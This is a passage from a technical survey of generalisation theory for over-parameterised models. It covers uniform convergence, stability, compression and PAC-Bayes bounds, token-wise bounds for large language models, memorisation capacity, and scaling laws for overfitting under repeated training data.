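Zhou and colleagues keep the trained model but change the hypothesis class. They study linear regression with a few useful features and very many "junk" features that are unrelated to the label. The minimum-norm solution fits the noise exactly, yet its test loss approaches the noise variance σ², the lowest possible value.

Two-sided bounds fail here too. If there are no useful features, reversing the signs of all the junk features changes the learner's predictions on the original training inputs from y to −y. Each error is then 2y, so the average squared error is 4σ². The test loss is close to σ², so any two-sided bound must be at least 3σ². To prove that the learner is nearly optimal, the bound would have to be close to σ².

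The function learned from the reversed data does not fit the original training set, so Zhou and colleagues exclude it by taking the maximum only over functions with zero training error and a limited norm. Textbooks have long used bounds of this type for data without noise. In the junk-features problem, if the norm is at most *a* times the smallest possible norm, the worst test loss approaches *a*²σ². The minimum-norm solution has a test loss of σ², and a solution with a norm 10% larger has a loss of at most 1.21σ². Neither a low norm nor an exact fit would be enough alone, but together they guarantee good predictions.

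The constant matters as much as the rate here. An older bound for smooth losses has the right form, but with a constant of 200,000 and an extra factor of ln³n. Such factors are harmless if the bound tends to zero, but a bound that should tend to σ² is useless if it is off by a factor of two.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, prove a bound with the right constant for normally distributed inputs. With high probability, every linear function that has norm at most B and fits the training data exactly satisfies

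test loss ≤ (1 + a small correction) × B²R²/n,

where R² is now the mean squared length of an input. This requires B to be at least the norm of the true coefficients. The main term is the square of BR/√n, the bound on Rademacher complexity for linear functions.

For the benign overfitting example, B is about 10, R² is 20 and n is 1,000, so the main term is 2. A refined version leaves out the ten strong directions when calculating R², which halves R² to 10 and the main term to about 1, close to the real test loss of 1.02. Because of the correction, however, the refined theorem would apply to this problem only with more than 80,000 examples, using the constant of 66 that the proof allows. The result explains why such a model works, but it can't yet be used in practice to certify the model's performance.

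### Other losses and small training errors

Most trained networks do not fit their data exactly. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, extend the result to functions with a positive training loss and to other loss functions. Their main tool is a smoothed version of the loss, called its Moreau envelope. For a prediction ŷ and a label y, it is

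f_λ(ŷ, y) = the minimum over u of f(u, y) + λ(u − ŷ)².

The smoothed loss lets the prediction move to a better value u but adds a penalty for the distance. Apart from a small term, the theorem bounds the smoothed test loss by the ordinary training loss plus λC²/n, where C measures the complexity of the function and is roughly its norm times the typical length of an input.

For squared error, the smoothed loss is just λ/(1 + λ) times the original. Dividing by this factor gives

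test loss ≤ (1 + 1/λ) × training loss + (1 + λ) × C²/n.

The best choice of λ turns this into a simple rule:

√(test loss) ≤ √(training loss) + C/√n.

When the training loss is 0, the bound reduces to C²/n, the bound for exact fits. If the training loss is 0.25 and C²/n = 0.04, the test loss is at most 0.49. The theory also covers some classifiers and allows labels that depend nonlinearly on the inputs.

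The inputs still have to be normally distributed, and the models are linear. In *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, Yang, Bai and Mei (2021) go one step further by studying networks with a fixed random first layer. They find a case where the classical bound over a norm ball becomes infinite, while the bound over exact fits remains informative. Koehler and colleagues describe deep networks as a remaining challenge. Uniform convergence can therefore explain how a model fits noise and still predicts well, but the proofs cover only models much simpler than deep networks.

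### What the trained model cannot reveal

Bartlett and Long prove a separate impossibility result that does not depend on uniform convergence. It applies to any bound on the excess risk that uses only the trained model, the number of examples n and the confidence level. For minimum-norm linear regression, every such bound must sometimes stay above a fixed constant while the true excess risk shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The only extra condition is that the bound must not get much worse when n grows a little.

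The proof compares two situations that produce the same kind of trained model. In one, new inputs come from a continuous distribution and never match the training inputs. In the other, all inputs come from a finite pool, so training inputs reappear in new data.

Fitting noise substantially increases the expected loss in the second case. If the learner draws n examples from a pool of n inputs, about 37% of the pool appears in the training set exactly once. At each of these inputs, the model predicts the single noisy label from the training set, which adds σ² to the expected loss. The excess risk is therefore at least 0.37σ². A bound that depends only on the model has the same value in both cases, so it must be large enough to hold in the worse one.

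Koehler and colleagues' bound does not contradict this theorem, because it relies on the training error being zero and concerns the gap instead of the excess risk. It also assumes normally distributed inputs, which excludes the finite pool.

### Algorithmic stability

Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff's *Stability and Generalization* (2002) developed another approach, based on the training procedure instead of the hypothesis class. A procedure is uniformly stable with constant β if replacing any one training example changes the loss on any other example, seen or unseen, by at most β.

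The average gap is then at most β, which we can show by replacing the first training example with a fresh one and retraining. The removed example is new data for the retrained model, so that model's loss on it is on average the test loss. The original model's loss on the same example is part of its training loss. The two losses differ by at most β, and the same holds for every other training example.

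Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer applied this to stochastic gradient descent in *Train faster, generalize better* (2016). They compared two runs that visit examples in the same order but differ in one of the n training examples. The runs' weights stay identical until they reach that example. If moving the weights a distance d changes the loss by at most Ld, each visit to the differing example adds at most 2αL to the distance between the runs' weights, where α is the step size.

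If the loss is convex and the steps are not too large, updates on shared examples never increase the distance. A run of T steps makes T/n visits to the different example on average, so

average gap ≤ 2αL² × T/n.

T/n is the number of epochs, and the number of parameters does not appear in the bound. With α = 0.01 and L = 1, the bound is 0.02 after one epoch and 0.2 after ten. After 50 epochs it reaches 1, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. With a fixed number of epochs, the bound shrinks as n grows only if the step size shrinks too.

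The losses of deep networks are not convex, so an update on a shared example can push the runs apart. If the curvature of the loss is at most s, each step can multiply the distance between the runs by up to 1 + αs. With α = 0.01 and s = 1, a small difference can double every 70 steps. An epoch with 50,000 examples and a batch size of 1 has 50,000 steps, so the bound soon becomes too large to be useful.

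Shrinking the step size limits this growth. Suppose s = 1 and the step size at step t is 1/t. The chance of meeting the differing example in the first k steps is at most k/n. If the two runs are still identical after k steps, later growth adds at most about T/(kn), ignoring constants. Choosing k = √T minimises the sum of these terms and gives a bound of order √T/n. Training for E epochs takes T = En steps, so the bound becomes √(E/n), which is the square-root rule with E in place of p.

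With 50,000 examples and 100 epochs, √(E/n) is only 0.045. But the theorem's step size would fall to 1/50,000 by the end of the first epoch, while Nagarajan and Kolter used a constant 0.1. The theorem therefore describes training with much smaller steps than most networks use.

Uniform stability must also hold for random labels, on which Zhang and colleagues' networks had a gap of about 0.9. With their training settings, β for the error rate must therefore be at least that large. A useful stability bound must depend on the data as well as the training procedure. Nagarajan and Kolter still call stability a promising alternative, because their argument against uniform convergence does not apply to it.

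### Comparing measures on many networks

A bound can be far too large and still rank networks correctly by their generalisation gaps. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), Yiding Jiang, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues tested how well over 40 measures did this. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings and compared the measures with the observed gaps. Measures of how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights did best overall. A bound based on the product of spectral norms tended to be larger for the networks with smaller gaps.

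*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite et al., 2020) objects to judging measures by their average score, because a measure can score well on average and still fail whenever one particular setting changes. The paper argues that a theory of generalisation should work across all the conditions it claims to cover, so its worst results matter more than its average.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) calls a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true test loss for every learning algorithm and every distribution. It proves that no bound based only on the trained model and the training set can be uniformly tight when the model class is rich compared with n.

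Suppose a class can label d points in every possible way, and n is half of d. One learner starts with the correct function and keeps it because it fits the training data, so its test error is 0. Another learner picks at random among the functions that fit the training data. It is wrong on about half of the points it has not seen, so its test error is at least about 1/4. Both have a training error of 0, and if the labels are random, no one can tell from the function and the data which learner produced the function. Any estimate of the test error based on the function and the data is therefore off by at least about 1/8 for one of the two learners.

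The theorem shows that any estimator that does well on the lucky learners must fail on roughly half of all the other combinations of learner and labelling.

Knowing the learning algorithm helps only to a limited extent. Gastpar and colleagues illustrate this with parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among certain input digits is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learned parity function is either perfect or no better than guessing. With fewer examples than digits, several parity functions fit the training data. A learner that favours some of them succeeds if the true function is one of those it favours, but we cannot always tell from the data whether it is.

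For the learners considered, any estimate of the test error is off by at least 0.25 with probability at least 14% for some parity function. In a similar problem with 11 labels, it is off by about 0.45 with probability above 40%, which is only slightly better than choosing at random between perfect and chance-level performance.

These theorems average over labellings that have no connection to the inputs, whereas the labels of real photographs depend on what the photographs show. The theorems therefore do not rule out a bound that is tight for ordinary networks on ordinary images and loose elsewhere. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that uniform tightness may be the wrong requirement, since anyone can check how tight a bound is for a particular trained model. They advise researchers who propose a new bound to state the distributions or algorithms for which it is supposed to be tight.

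### How much is left of uniform convergence?

According to Nagarajan and Kolter, a satisfactory bound should be small, depend on width and depth as the real gap does, apply to the network as trained, increase when some labels are wrong, and fall with n at the observed rate. In 2019, no known bound met all five criteria. They concluded that researchers should look beyond uniform convergence for a full explanation.

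The later work on linear models suggests that uniform convergence bounds can be almost exact when they take the training error into account, though they fail when they ignore it. Nobody in this line of work has extended the sharp results to deep networks, so for those networks the case against uniform convergence is still the stronger one.

Wilson, by contrast, sees no need for a new theory, because a bound can depend on how much the trained model can be compressed. This might work because, as Nagarajan and Kolter's conjecture suggests, compressing a network may remove the small fluctuations that make uniform convergence bounds fail. The bound then applies to the compressed network, which may not make the same predictions as the original.

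## Can bounds based on compressed size give useful numbers?

The counting bound for finite classes counts a model with p parameters of b bits each as pb bits, whichever values training picks. A small change to the proof replaces pb with the length of the trained model's description, so a model that compresses well gets a better bound. Researchers have used this to prove guarantees better than random guessing for image classifiers and for language models with billions of parameters.

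### A prior instead of a count

The union bound gave each of the N functions an equal share, δ/N, of the allowed failure probability. The shares need not be equal. Before seeing the data, we can give each function h a weight P(h), with weights that add up to at most 1, and let the guarantee for h fail with probability P(h)δ. These probabilities still add up to at most δ. Hoeffding's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function h in the class satisfies

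gap of h ≤ Δ√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)),

where Δ is the width of the range of the loss. Equal weights of 1/N give back the counting bound. The weights form a prior, but nobody has to believe in it. Wilson points out that the training method need not use the prior, and that a poor choice only makes the bound looser.

A file format supplies suitable weights. Suppose that each function has a code of L(h) bits and that no code is the beginning of another. The numbers 2^(−L(h)) then add up to at most 1, so we can use them as the prior:

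gap of h ≤ Δ√((L(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

To calculate the bound, an engineer trains a network by any method, compresses it and measures the file.

Unlike Rademacher complexity, this bound can be smaller for true labels than for random ones. If a network fits 50,000 random labels from ten classes, anyone with the network and the pictures can read off the labels. Random labels cannot be compressed, so the network's description needs about 50,000 × log₂10, or 166,000 bits. This makes the bound at least 1.07, a minimum that does not apply to true labels. The gap Zhang and colleagues measured with random labels was about 0.90.

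Wilson reports that Sanae Lotfi and others proved in 2022 that a CIFAR-10 classifier with millions of parameters had an error rate of at most 16.6%, with 95% confidence. Under the formula above, even a network with no training errors would need a description of less than 4,000 bits, or about 500 bytes, to get this bound. Lotfi's group reached very small sizes by training in a subspace, which means they chose a limited number of random directions in the space of weights and adjusted the weights only along those directions. The description then needs only a random seed and one coordinate per direction. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues acknowledge in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) that such methods heavily alter the usual training procedure.

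The choice of code matters when descriptions are this short. Wilson notes that switching to another programming language lengthens the shortest description by at most the size of a compiler, typically some kilobytes, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. But for CIFAR-10, one extra kilobyte would raise the bound from 0.17 to about 0.29.

### Randomised networks and PAC-Bayes

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the argument to a learner that draws its function at random from a distribution Q, which it may choose after seeing the data. One version, due to Olivier Catoni, appears in Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* For losses between 0 and 1 and any positive number λ fixed in advance,

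average test loss ≤ average training loss + λ(KL + ln(1/δ)) + 1/(8nλ).

The averages are over Q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)). With the best λ, the terms after the training loss add up to √((KL + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). If Q always picks the same function h, KL equals ln(1/P(h)) and the formula reduces to the previous bound.

One of their examples has 500 training points and two classifiers, one that makes no training errors and one that is wrong half the time. The prior gives each a weight of 1/2. With λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.062. Only 0.007 of this comes from choosing between the classifiers, while 0.030 comes from the confidence level and 0.025 from the last term.

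Randomness helps because a network rarely needs exact weights. Suppose the prior for a weight is uniform between −1 and 1, and the network works equally well with any value in an interval of length 0.2. If Q is uniform on that interval, the weight adds ln 10 to KL, which is 3.3 bits, compared with the 16 or 32 bits it takes up in the file. A weight that makes no difference adds nothing. The bound is therefore smaller for flat solutions, where small changes in the weights do little harm. Sensitivity to such changes was also the best predictor of the gap in the large comparison by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues.

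In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) chose Q by minimising the bound itself. They obtained what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more parameters than examples. Their networks had millions of parameters, at least ten times the number of training examples. Wilson adds that the bounds were vacuous when the labels were noisy, as they should be. The guarantee applies to the randomised network, not to one with fixed weights.

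Later researchers got tighter bounds by training the prior on part of the data and using the rest to compute the bound. This is legitimate, but the second part could instead serve as a test set. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared the two options in fourteen published cases, and the test set gave the better guarantee in thirteen. *Calibrating your confidence* (2026) also reports that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are much weaker than estimates from held-out data.

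A related approach asks how much the trained weights reveal about the training data. Suppose we take as the prior the learner's average output distribution over all possible training sets. The average of KL is then the mutual information I between the data and the weights, and

average gap ≤ Δ√(I/(2n)).

Xu and Raginsky (2017) developed bounds of this kind in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*. A learner that ignores its data has I = 0 and no average gap. A learner that picks one of N functions has an I of at most ln N, which again leads to the counting bound. But I depends on the unknown distribution, so it can't be calculated from a trained network alone. It can also be infinite when the gap is tiny. For example, a learner that predicts the exact average of 1,000 real numbers has only a tiny gap, but that average has infinitely many digits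 that depend on the data. Xu and Raginsky suggest adding random noise to the learner's output to limit the information.

### Documents or tokens?

Language models raise a further problem because their usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, can be arbitrarily large. Mixing the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing limits the loss. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the loss on a token can't exceed ln(500,000), or 13.1 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), and mixing raises it by at most 0.11 nats.

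The other problem is whether to count documents or tokens as examples. If a document has 1,000 tokens, counting documents instead of tokens makes the bound about 32 times as large. The first non-vacuous bounds for language models counted documents, and Finzi and colleagues report that these bounds required compressing models by a factor of more than 100. The compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

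Lotfi and colleagues showed that the square-root bound still holds when n is the number of tokens, even though tokens depend on each other. For a fixed model, they compare the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text. This difference is zero on average, whatever the preceding text, so by Azuma's inequality the sum of these differences concentrates much like a sum of independent terms.

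They applied it to LLaMA2 models whose weights had been rounded to 2 bits each, using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens:

| Model | Bound on the loss (bits per token) | Bound on the error rate for the next token |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| 13 billion | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| 70 billion | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Uniform guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

These models write good text, and the bounds are far from vacuous. But the bounds get worse as the models grow, because at 2 bits per parameter the size term is proportional to the square root of parameters over n. With n fixed, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters multiplies that term by about 3.2, which outweighs the better fit.

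The bounds reflect more than word frequencies. On a smaller dataset, the best bound for a table of how often each token follows another was 10.5 bits, while the bound for a compressed GPT-2 was 7.6 bits.

A token-wise bound covers the loss when each next token is redrawn and the text before it is kept, so it leaves out new contexts. If the preceding text always determined the next token, redrawing would change nothing, and a model that had memorised every training context would have no token-wise gap even if it failed on all other text. Lotfi and colleagues reply that most contexts allow many continuations, so a model that had only memorised the training text would do badly on redrawn tokens. They also estimated the redrawn loss for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. This is weak support, since GPT-2 comes in only four sizes and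 larger models tend to be better at everything.

### A bound for compute-optimal language models

Finzi and colleagues improved the token-wise bound for models trained by the usual recipe of about 20 tokens per parameter. Their bound depends on the complexity

C = (p/n) × b·ln 2,

apart from a negligible term for the confidence level. Here b is the number of bits per parameter after rounding and n is the number of tokens, so C is the size of the compressed model in nats per training token. With high probability, the token-wise test loss of the rounded and smoothed model exceeds the training loss of the original model by at most

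C·ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap,

where V is the size of the vocabulary and the quantisation gap is the increase in training loss from rounding the weights. Σ measures how much the loss on each token differs from its expected value under the model's own predictions.

The previous bound multiplied the full range of the loss, which is at least ln V, by √(C/2). In the new bound, ln V multiplies C itself, and a separate square-root term contains the much smaller Σ. This resembles the rates for classifiers with few errors, which added a linear term to a square-root term that shrank with the error rate.

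Finzi and colleagues give an example with V = 50,000, b = 3 and p/n = 1/20. They round C to 1/9 and ln V to 11:

| Term | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| C·ln V | 1.22 |
| √(2C), the cost of smoothing | 0.47 |
| Σ√C, with Σ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Quantisation gap | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.8 |

Without the rounding, the total is about 1.7. The old term alone, (ln V)√(C/2), would be about 2.5.

They then evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, a family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They took the version of each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter and rounded its weights to 4 bits. They left out the largest model because the rounding failed on it. For the two smallest, they had to interpolate between saved versions.

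The bound and the training loss both fell as the models grew. With 4 bits per parameter, C is 0.14 at every size, so C·ln V stays at about 1.5 and the smoothing term at about 0.53. The gap shrank because the other two terms fell. Σ fell roughly as 0.27 + 8,337/p^0.54, which reduced Σ√C from about 0.28 at 70 million parameters to 0.12 at 7 billion, and larger models lost less accuracy when their parameters were rounded.

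The guarantee is still loose. A training loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens. Adding 2.1 nats raises this to about 60, even though the observed gap is extremely small. Most of the bound also comes from terms that do not shrink, so 4-bit rounding cannot show that the gap vanishes with scale.

### How much information does a model store?

A large model may contain much less information than its 4-bit file. To estimate how much it contains, Finzi and colleagues imagine a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the training text piece by piece, using the current model's predictions to shorten each message, and both then train on the new piece. At the end, the receiver has the text and the trained model. The total length of the messages is the area under the loss curve. Subtracting the length of the same text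 coded with the final model gives an estimate of the information in the model.

For the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly as 600,000 × √p bits. At a billion parameters that is 19 bits per parameter, far more than the 4 bits used by 4-bit rounding. The two become equal at around 20 billion parameters, and at a trillion parameters the formula gives 0.6 bits per parameter. If the trend continues with p/n fixed, C falls towards zero and the bound on the gap falls with it. But the trend comes from models well below the crossover, and the subtraction does not produce an actual code for the model.

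*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) provides a rigorous replacement. A "student" model trains on text that it generates itself, and a "teacher" model trained on real data selects which samples the student uses. The sender and receiver generate the same list of candidates from a shared random seed, so the sender only has to transmit the position of the chosen one. If the teacher and student make the same predictions, almost any candidate will do, so the message is very short. Otherwise, its length is roughly the KL divergence between their predictions. The receiver can rebuild the student from these messages without the teacher or the real data.

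The resulting code takes about 1 bit per parameter for language models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, and the number of bits per parameter falls as the models grow. At 1 bit per parameter, C·ln V is about 0.38 and the smoothing term 0.26, compared with 1.5 and 0.53 for 4-bit rounding. The paper also finds that larger models need fewer bits in total to reach the same loss, despite having more parameters. Estimating code length from parameter count therefore gives the wrong size and, for models with the same loss, the wrong direction of change.

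The code describes the student, not the original model, and calculating its length requires a special training run. Sending the messages would take impractically long, because the number of candidates the sender must search grows exponentially with the KL divergence. But the bound needs only the length of the code, which is easy to calculate.

Compression can also start from a model trained earlier on other data, because the prior only has to be fixed before the data used in the bound is seen. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for language models further trained on tasks with checkable answers, and encodes only the change in the weights.

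Other researchers have measured how much a model can store at most. On random data there is nothing to learn except the data itself, so any improvement in predicting the training examples is memorisation. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random sequences and found that memorisation stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Other set-ups give lower figures:

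- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds 0.78 to 0.83 bits for small transformers trained on random labels.
- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) finds 2.0 bits per trained parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen language model. This is a lower bound, because training was short and the measure ignored partly learned sequences.

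The figures depend on the task and the length of training, but they all show capacity roughly proportional to p. Counting parameters is therefore about right for random data. If a model has memorised 3.6 random bits per parameter, no code could compress it to much less than 3.6 bits per parameter.

For ordinary text, by contrast, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter can store only 0.18 bits per token if its capacity is 3.6 bits per parameter. A loss of 2 nats is 2.9 bits per token, so the model could memorise at most about 6% of the text's unpredictable content. The code of Qiu and colleagues suggests that such models use less than a third of their capacity.

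### Does compressibility explain the small gap?

Wilson argues that these bounds remove the supposed mystery of over-parameterised networks, because a huge hypothesis class does not harm generalisation if the model prefers simple functions. Wilson's example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that increases with the power of x. It fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can also fit pure noise. Zhang and colleagues had asked for a formal measure by which large networks are simple, and Wilson proposes compressed size.

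This convincingly explains why the gap is small once a network is known to be compressible, but it does not explain why training finds compressible networks in the first place. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own estimate, which takes the shape of the loss curve as given.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues make the objection precise by proving that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best achievable guarantee depends only on the distribution of training losses among functions drawn from the prior. To guarantee an error rate of 1.5% with 60,000 examples, Catoni's bound requires the prior to put a weight of at least 5 × 10⁻¹² on classifiers with a training error below 1.65%. This means that about 37 bits must be enough to single out the good classifiers. A prior that already sorted handwritten digits perfectly into 20 groups, and only had to assign a digit to each group at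 random, would still put too little weight on good classifiers, about 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

For a classifier with no training errors, a sharper bound of order 1/n allows a longer description, of about 1,300 bits. Even so, most of the knowledge needed to classify digits has to be in the prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that the success of compression bounds is evidence for compression as an explanation of generalisation, and that PAC-Bayes itself adds little to that explanation.

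Wilson offers a partial explanation of why training finds such functions. Simple solutions tend to be flat, so they occupy much more of the weight space than complicated ones, and almost any search is likely to find one. In experiments from 2022, researchers drew weights at random until a network fit its training data, and the resulting networks predicted new data about as well as networks trained by gradient descent.

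PAC-Bayes explains why this could work. If a share m of all weight settings fits the data, drawing at random until one fits gives a KL divergence of ln(1/m). With 1,000 examples and a fit in one of every million draws, the average test error is at most about 0.09. But random guessing cannot find a fit for a modern network and dataset, so these experiments do not show how large m is in that case. Wilson also regards it as an open question why larger networks seem more strongly biased towards simple functions.

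## How does the measured gap grow when networks reuse their training data?

Language models have a much smaller generalisation gap than the bounds guarantee, partly because they see most of their text only once. When training repeats data, the gap grows, and experiments can measure how overfitting depends on p and n. Three studies from 2026 fit exponents to this dependence. The square-root rule would require 0.5 for both p and n, but the fitted values range from 0 to about 1.4.

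### Why one epoch leaves almost no gap

During the first epoch, training computes the loss on each batch before using that batch to update the weights. The weights at that moment depend only on earlier batches, so the new batch works as test data. Its loss equals the current model's test loss on average, whatever p and n are, so the training curve of a one-epoch run matches the test curve apart from noise.

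The generalisation gap is slightly different, because it uses the finished model's loss on all its training data, including batches it has already learned from. This gap can be positive even after one epoch. Bryant and Liu cite earlier work in which large language models memorised some passages word for word the first time they saw them. But each example has directly influenced the weights only once, so the effect on the average loss is usually small. From the second epoch onwards, the model has already seen the incoming batches, so the training curve starts to fall below the test curve.

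### Excess test loss is not the gap

Most studies of repeated data report the excess test loss, which is how much worse a model does on new data than it would have done with fresh training data. Suppose a model trained on fresh text has a test loss of 3.00. The same model, trained for several epochs on a smaller text, has a training loss of 2.80 and a test loss of 3.05 (the figures are invented). The excess test loss is 0.05, but the gap is 0.25. If the gap of the model with fresh data is negligible, then

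gap = excess test loss + (loss with fresh data − training loss with repeated data).

In least squares with few parameters, the two corresponding terms are nearly equal, so the gap and the excess loss both grow like p/n, but this need not hold for networks.

The gap and the test loss can move in opposite directions. Chai and Xiong (2026) found this in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* when they changed the order of repeated text. Some of their models went through the whole text once per epoch, while others saw each section several times in a row before moving on to the next. For a model with 511 million parameters and eight repetitions, the second order reduced the gap between unseen and seen text from 0.10 to 0.005 bits per byte. But it made the test loss worse, by up to 0.46 bits per byte across the experiment. The model had probably forgotten much of the early text by the end of training,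 so it did almost as badly on seen text as on unseen text.

### Kaplan's law

An early law for overfitting comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. In the form that Bryant and Liu restate, the test loss is

loss = [(p₀/p)^r + n₀/n]^s,

where p₀, n₀, r and s are fitted constants and r is about 0.74. Dividing by the loss with unlimited data gives

loss with n examples / loss with unlimited data = [1 + c·p^0.74/n]^s,

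where c combines the other constants. Overfitting therefore depends on p and n only through p^0.74/n. When it is small, it is proportional to this ratio, so the exponents are 0.74 for p and 1 for n. A model with ten times as many parameters needs about 5.5 times as much data to keep the relative excess constant. Under the square-root rule, it would need ten times as much.

The law compares a model with what the same model could do with unlimited data. It never predicts that a larger model has a higher test loss, because the first term only shrinks as p grows. The formula also uses the same constants for overfitting and the benefits of size, so nobody can fit the two overfitting exponents separately.

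### Separate exponents for parameters and data

Bryant and Liu fit those exponents separately. Their formula is

loss = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/p^α + b/T^β + c·p^γ/n^δ.

Here E is the lowest achievable loss, L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and T is the number of examples seen, counting repetitions. The three terms of h stand for a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting.

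They trained four kinds of network:

- fully connected networks on MNIST
- convolutional networks on CIFAR-100
- Fourier neural operators, which predicted the pressure of a fluid in a porous material (a problem called Darcy flow)
- small transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories

Some of the MNIST networks saw the same ten pictures about 10,000 times.

In all four experiments, γ was between 0 and 0.11, far below the square-root rule's value of 1/2. The other exponent, δ, ranged from 0.48 to 1.22. It was closest to the rule's value of 1/2 on TinyStories, at 0.480 (95% interval 0.459 to 0.505). But γ on TinyStories was only 0.032, so doubling the number of parameters would increase the overfitting term by about 2%, compared with 41% under the square-root rule.

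Bryant and Liu also tried replacing the overfitting term with c·(p/n)^γ, which forces p and n to share an exponent. The typical error of the fitted loss rose from about 14% to 62% on MNIST, from 6% to 32% on CIFAR-100, from 12% to 32% on Darcy flow and from 8% to 13% on TinyStories. The square-root rule fixes γ at 1/2, so using it in this formula could not give a lower error on the same data.

The exponents describe the overfitting term h, and the loss itself changes more slowly when h is large. At the centre of the MNIST experiment, h is 0.38. Doubling n lowers h by 33% but lowers the part of the loss above E by only about 26%.

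We can learn little about γ and δ from language models trained for a single epoch. Because the number of examples seen equals the number of distinct examples, the fit cannot easily separate overfitting from too little training. For one published set of 35 such models, the 95% interval for γ runs from 0.08 to 6.7.

### A penalty for repeated text

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* adds an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla law, a standard formula for language models trained for one epoch:

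loss = E + A/p^α + B/n^β.

The researchers fitted this law to one-epoch runs, then used it to predict the loss after k epochs as if all kn tokens were new. The penalty for repetition was the amount by which the real loss exceeded this prediction.

In their repeated runs, they trained models with 25 to 500 million parameters for up to 16 epochs on 50 to 800 million distinct tokens of web text from the FineWeb dataset. Unlike Bryant and Liu, they recorded the loss at the end of training, even if it had been lower earlier.

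The simplest penalty tested, P·(k − 1)·p/n, has P as its only fitted constant and explained 95% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs. An older law by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues explained only 58%. In that law, repeated tokens add less and less value but can never make a model worse.

Allowing an exponent on p/n gave 1.05 ± 0.19, where the uncertainty comes from refitting the law to resampled runs. An exponent of 1/2 is almost three times this uncertainty away. With separate exponents for everything, the penalty became

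P·(k − 1)^1.68 × p^1.35/n^0.85,

and explained more than 99% of the variation. The uncertainty is 0.16 for the exponent of k − 1 and 0.07 for that of p. Doubling the parameters multiplies this penalty by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 1.8. For a model with 250 million parameters trained for eight epochs on 200 million tokens, it is 0.135 ± 0.014 nats. A second set of runs, on educational web pages, gave nearly the same exponents.

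The researchers also tested the law's prediction of the best model size and number of epochs for 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computation. The law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, while the Chinchilla law, which doesn't account for overfitting, gave 700 million parameters and ten epochs. The larger model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss in nats) of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for the smaller one. This result supports a penalty that grows quickly with the number of epochs, but it is weaker evidence about the exact exponent of p, since both the model size and the number of epochs changed.

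### Comparing repeated text with fresh text

Chai and Xiong did not need to predict what fresh data would have achieved. For each repeated run, they trained the same model for one epoch on an equal total number of fresh tokens. Their main experiment used five model sizes, from 23 to 361 million parameters without embeddings (the weights that represent individual tokens), and up to 16 epochs. The excess test loss in bits per byte followed

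0.0203 × [(k − 1)·p/n]^1.07.

Here p includes the embeddings. The formula explained 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the excess loss, after the researchers left out differences too small to measure reliably. Allowing a separate exponent for p changed it by only 0.02. They give no uncertainty for the value 1.07.

The result depends on which parameters are counted. Embeddings make up 53% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 15% in the largest. When Chai and Xiong left them out, p/n no longer accounted for the whole effect of model size.

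The exponents also changed with the set-up. In a separate experiment on mixed sources, the exponent of n was 0.88 and the exponent of p, after the correction for size, was 0.42, so only the exponent of p was close to 1/2.

Another experiment supports the idea that p/n matters, but doesn't show which exponent is right. Chai and Xiong gave each model 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter, so p/n was the same at every size, not counting embeddings. On web pages, the best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 as the models grew from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. When they instead gave every model the same billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 15.3 at 127 million parameters to 3.6 at 2 billion.

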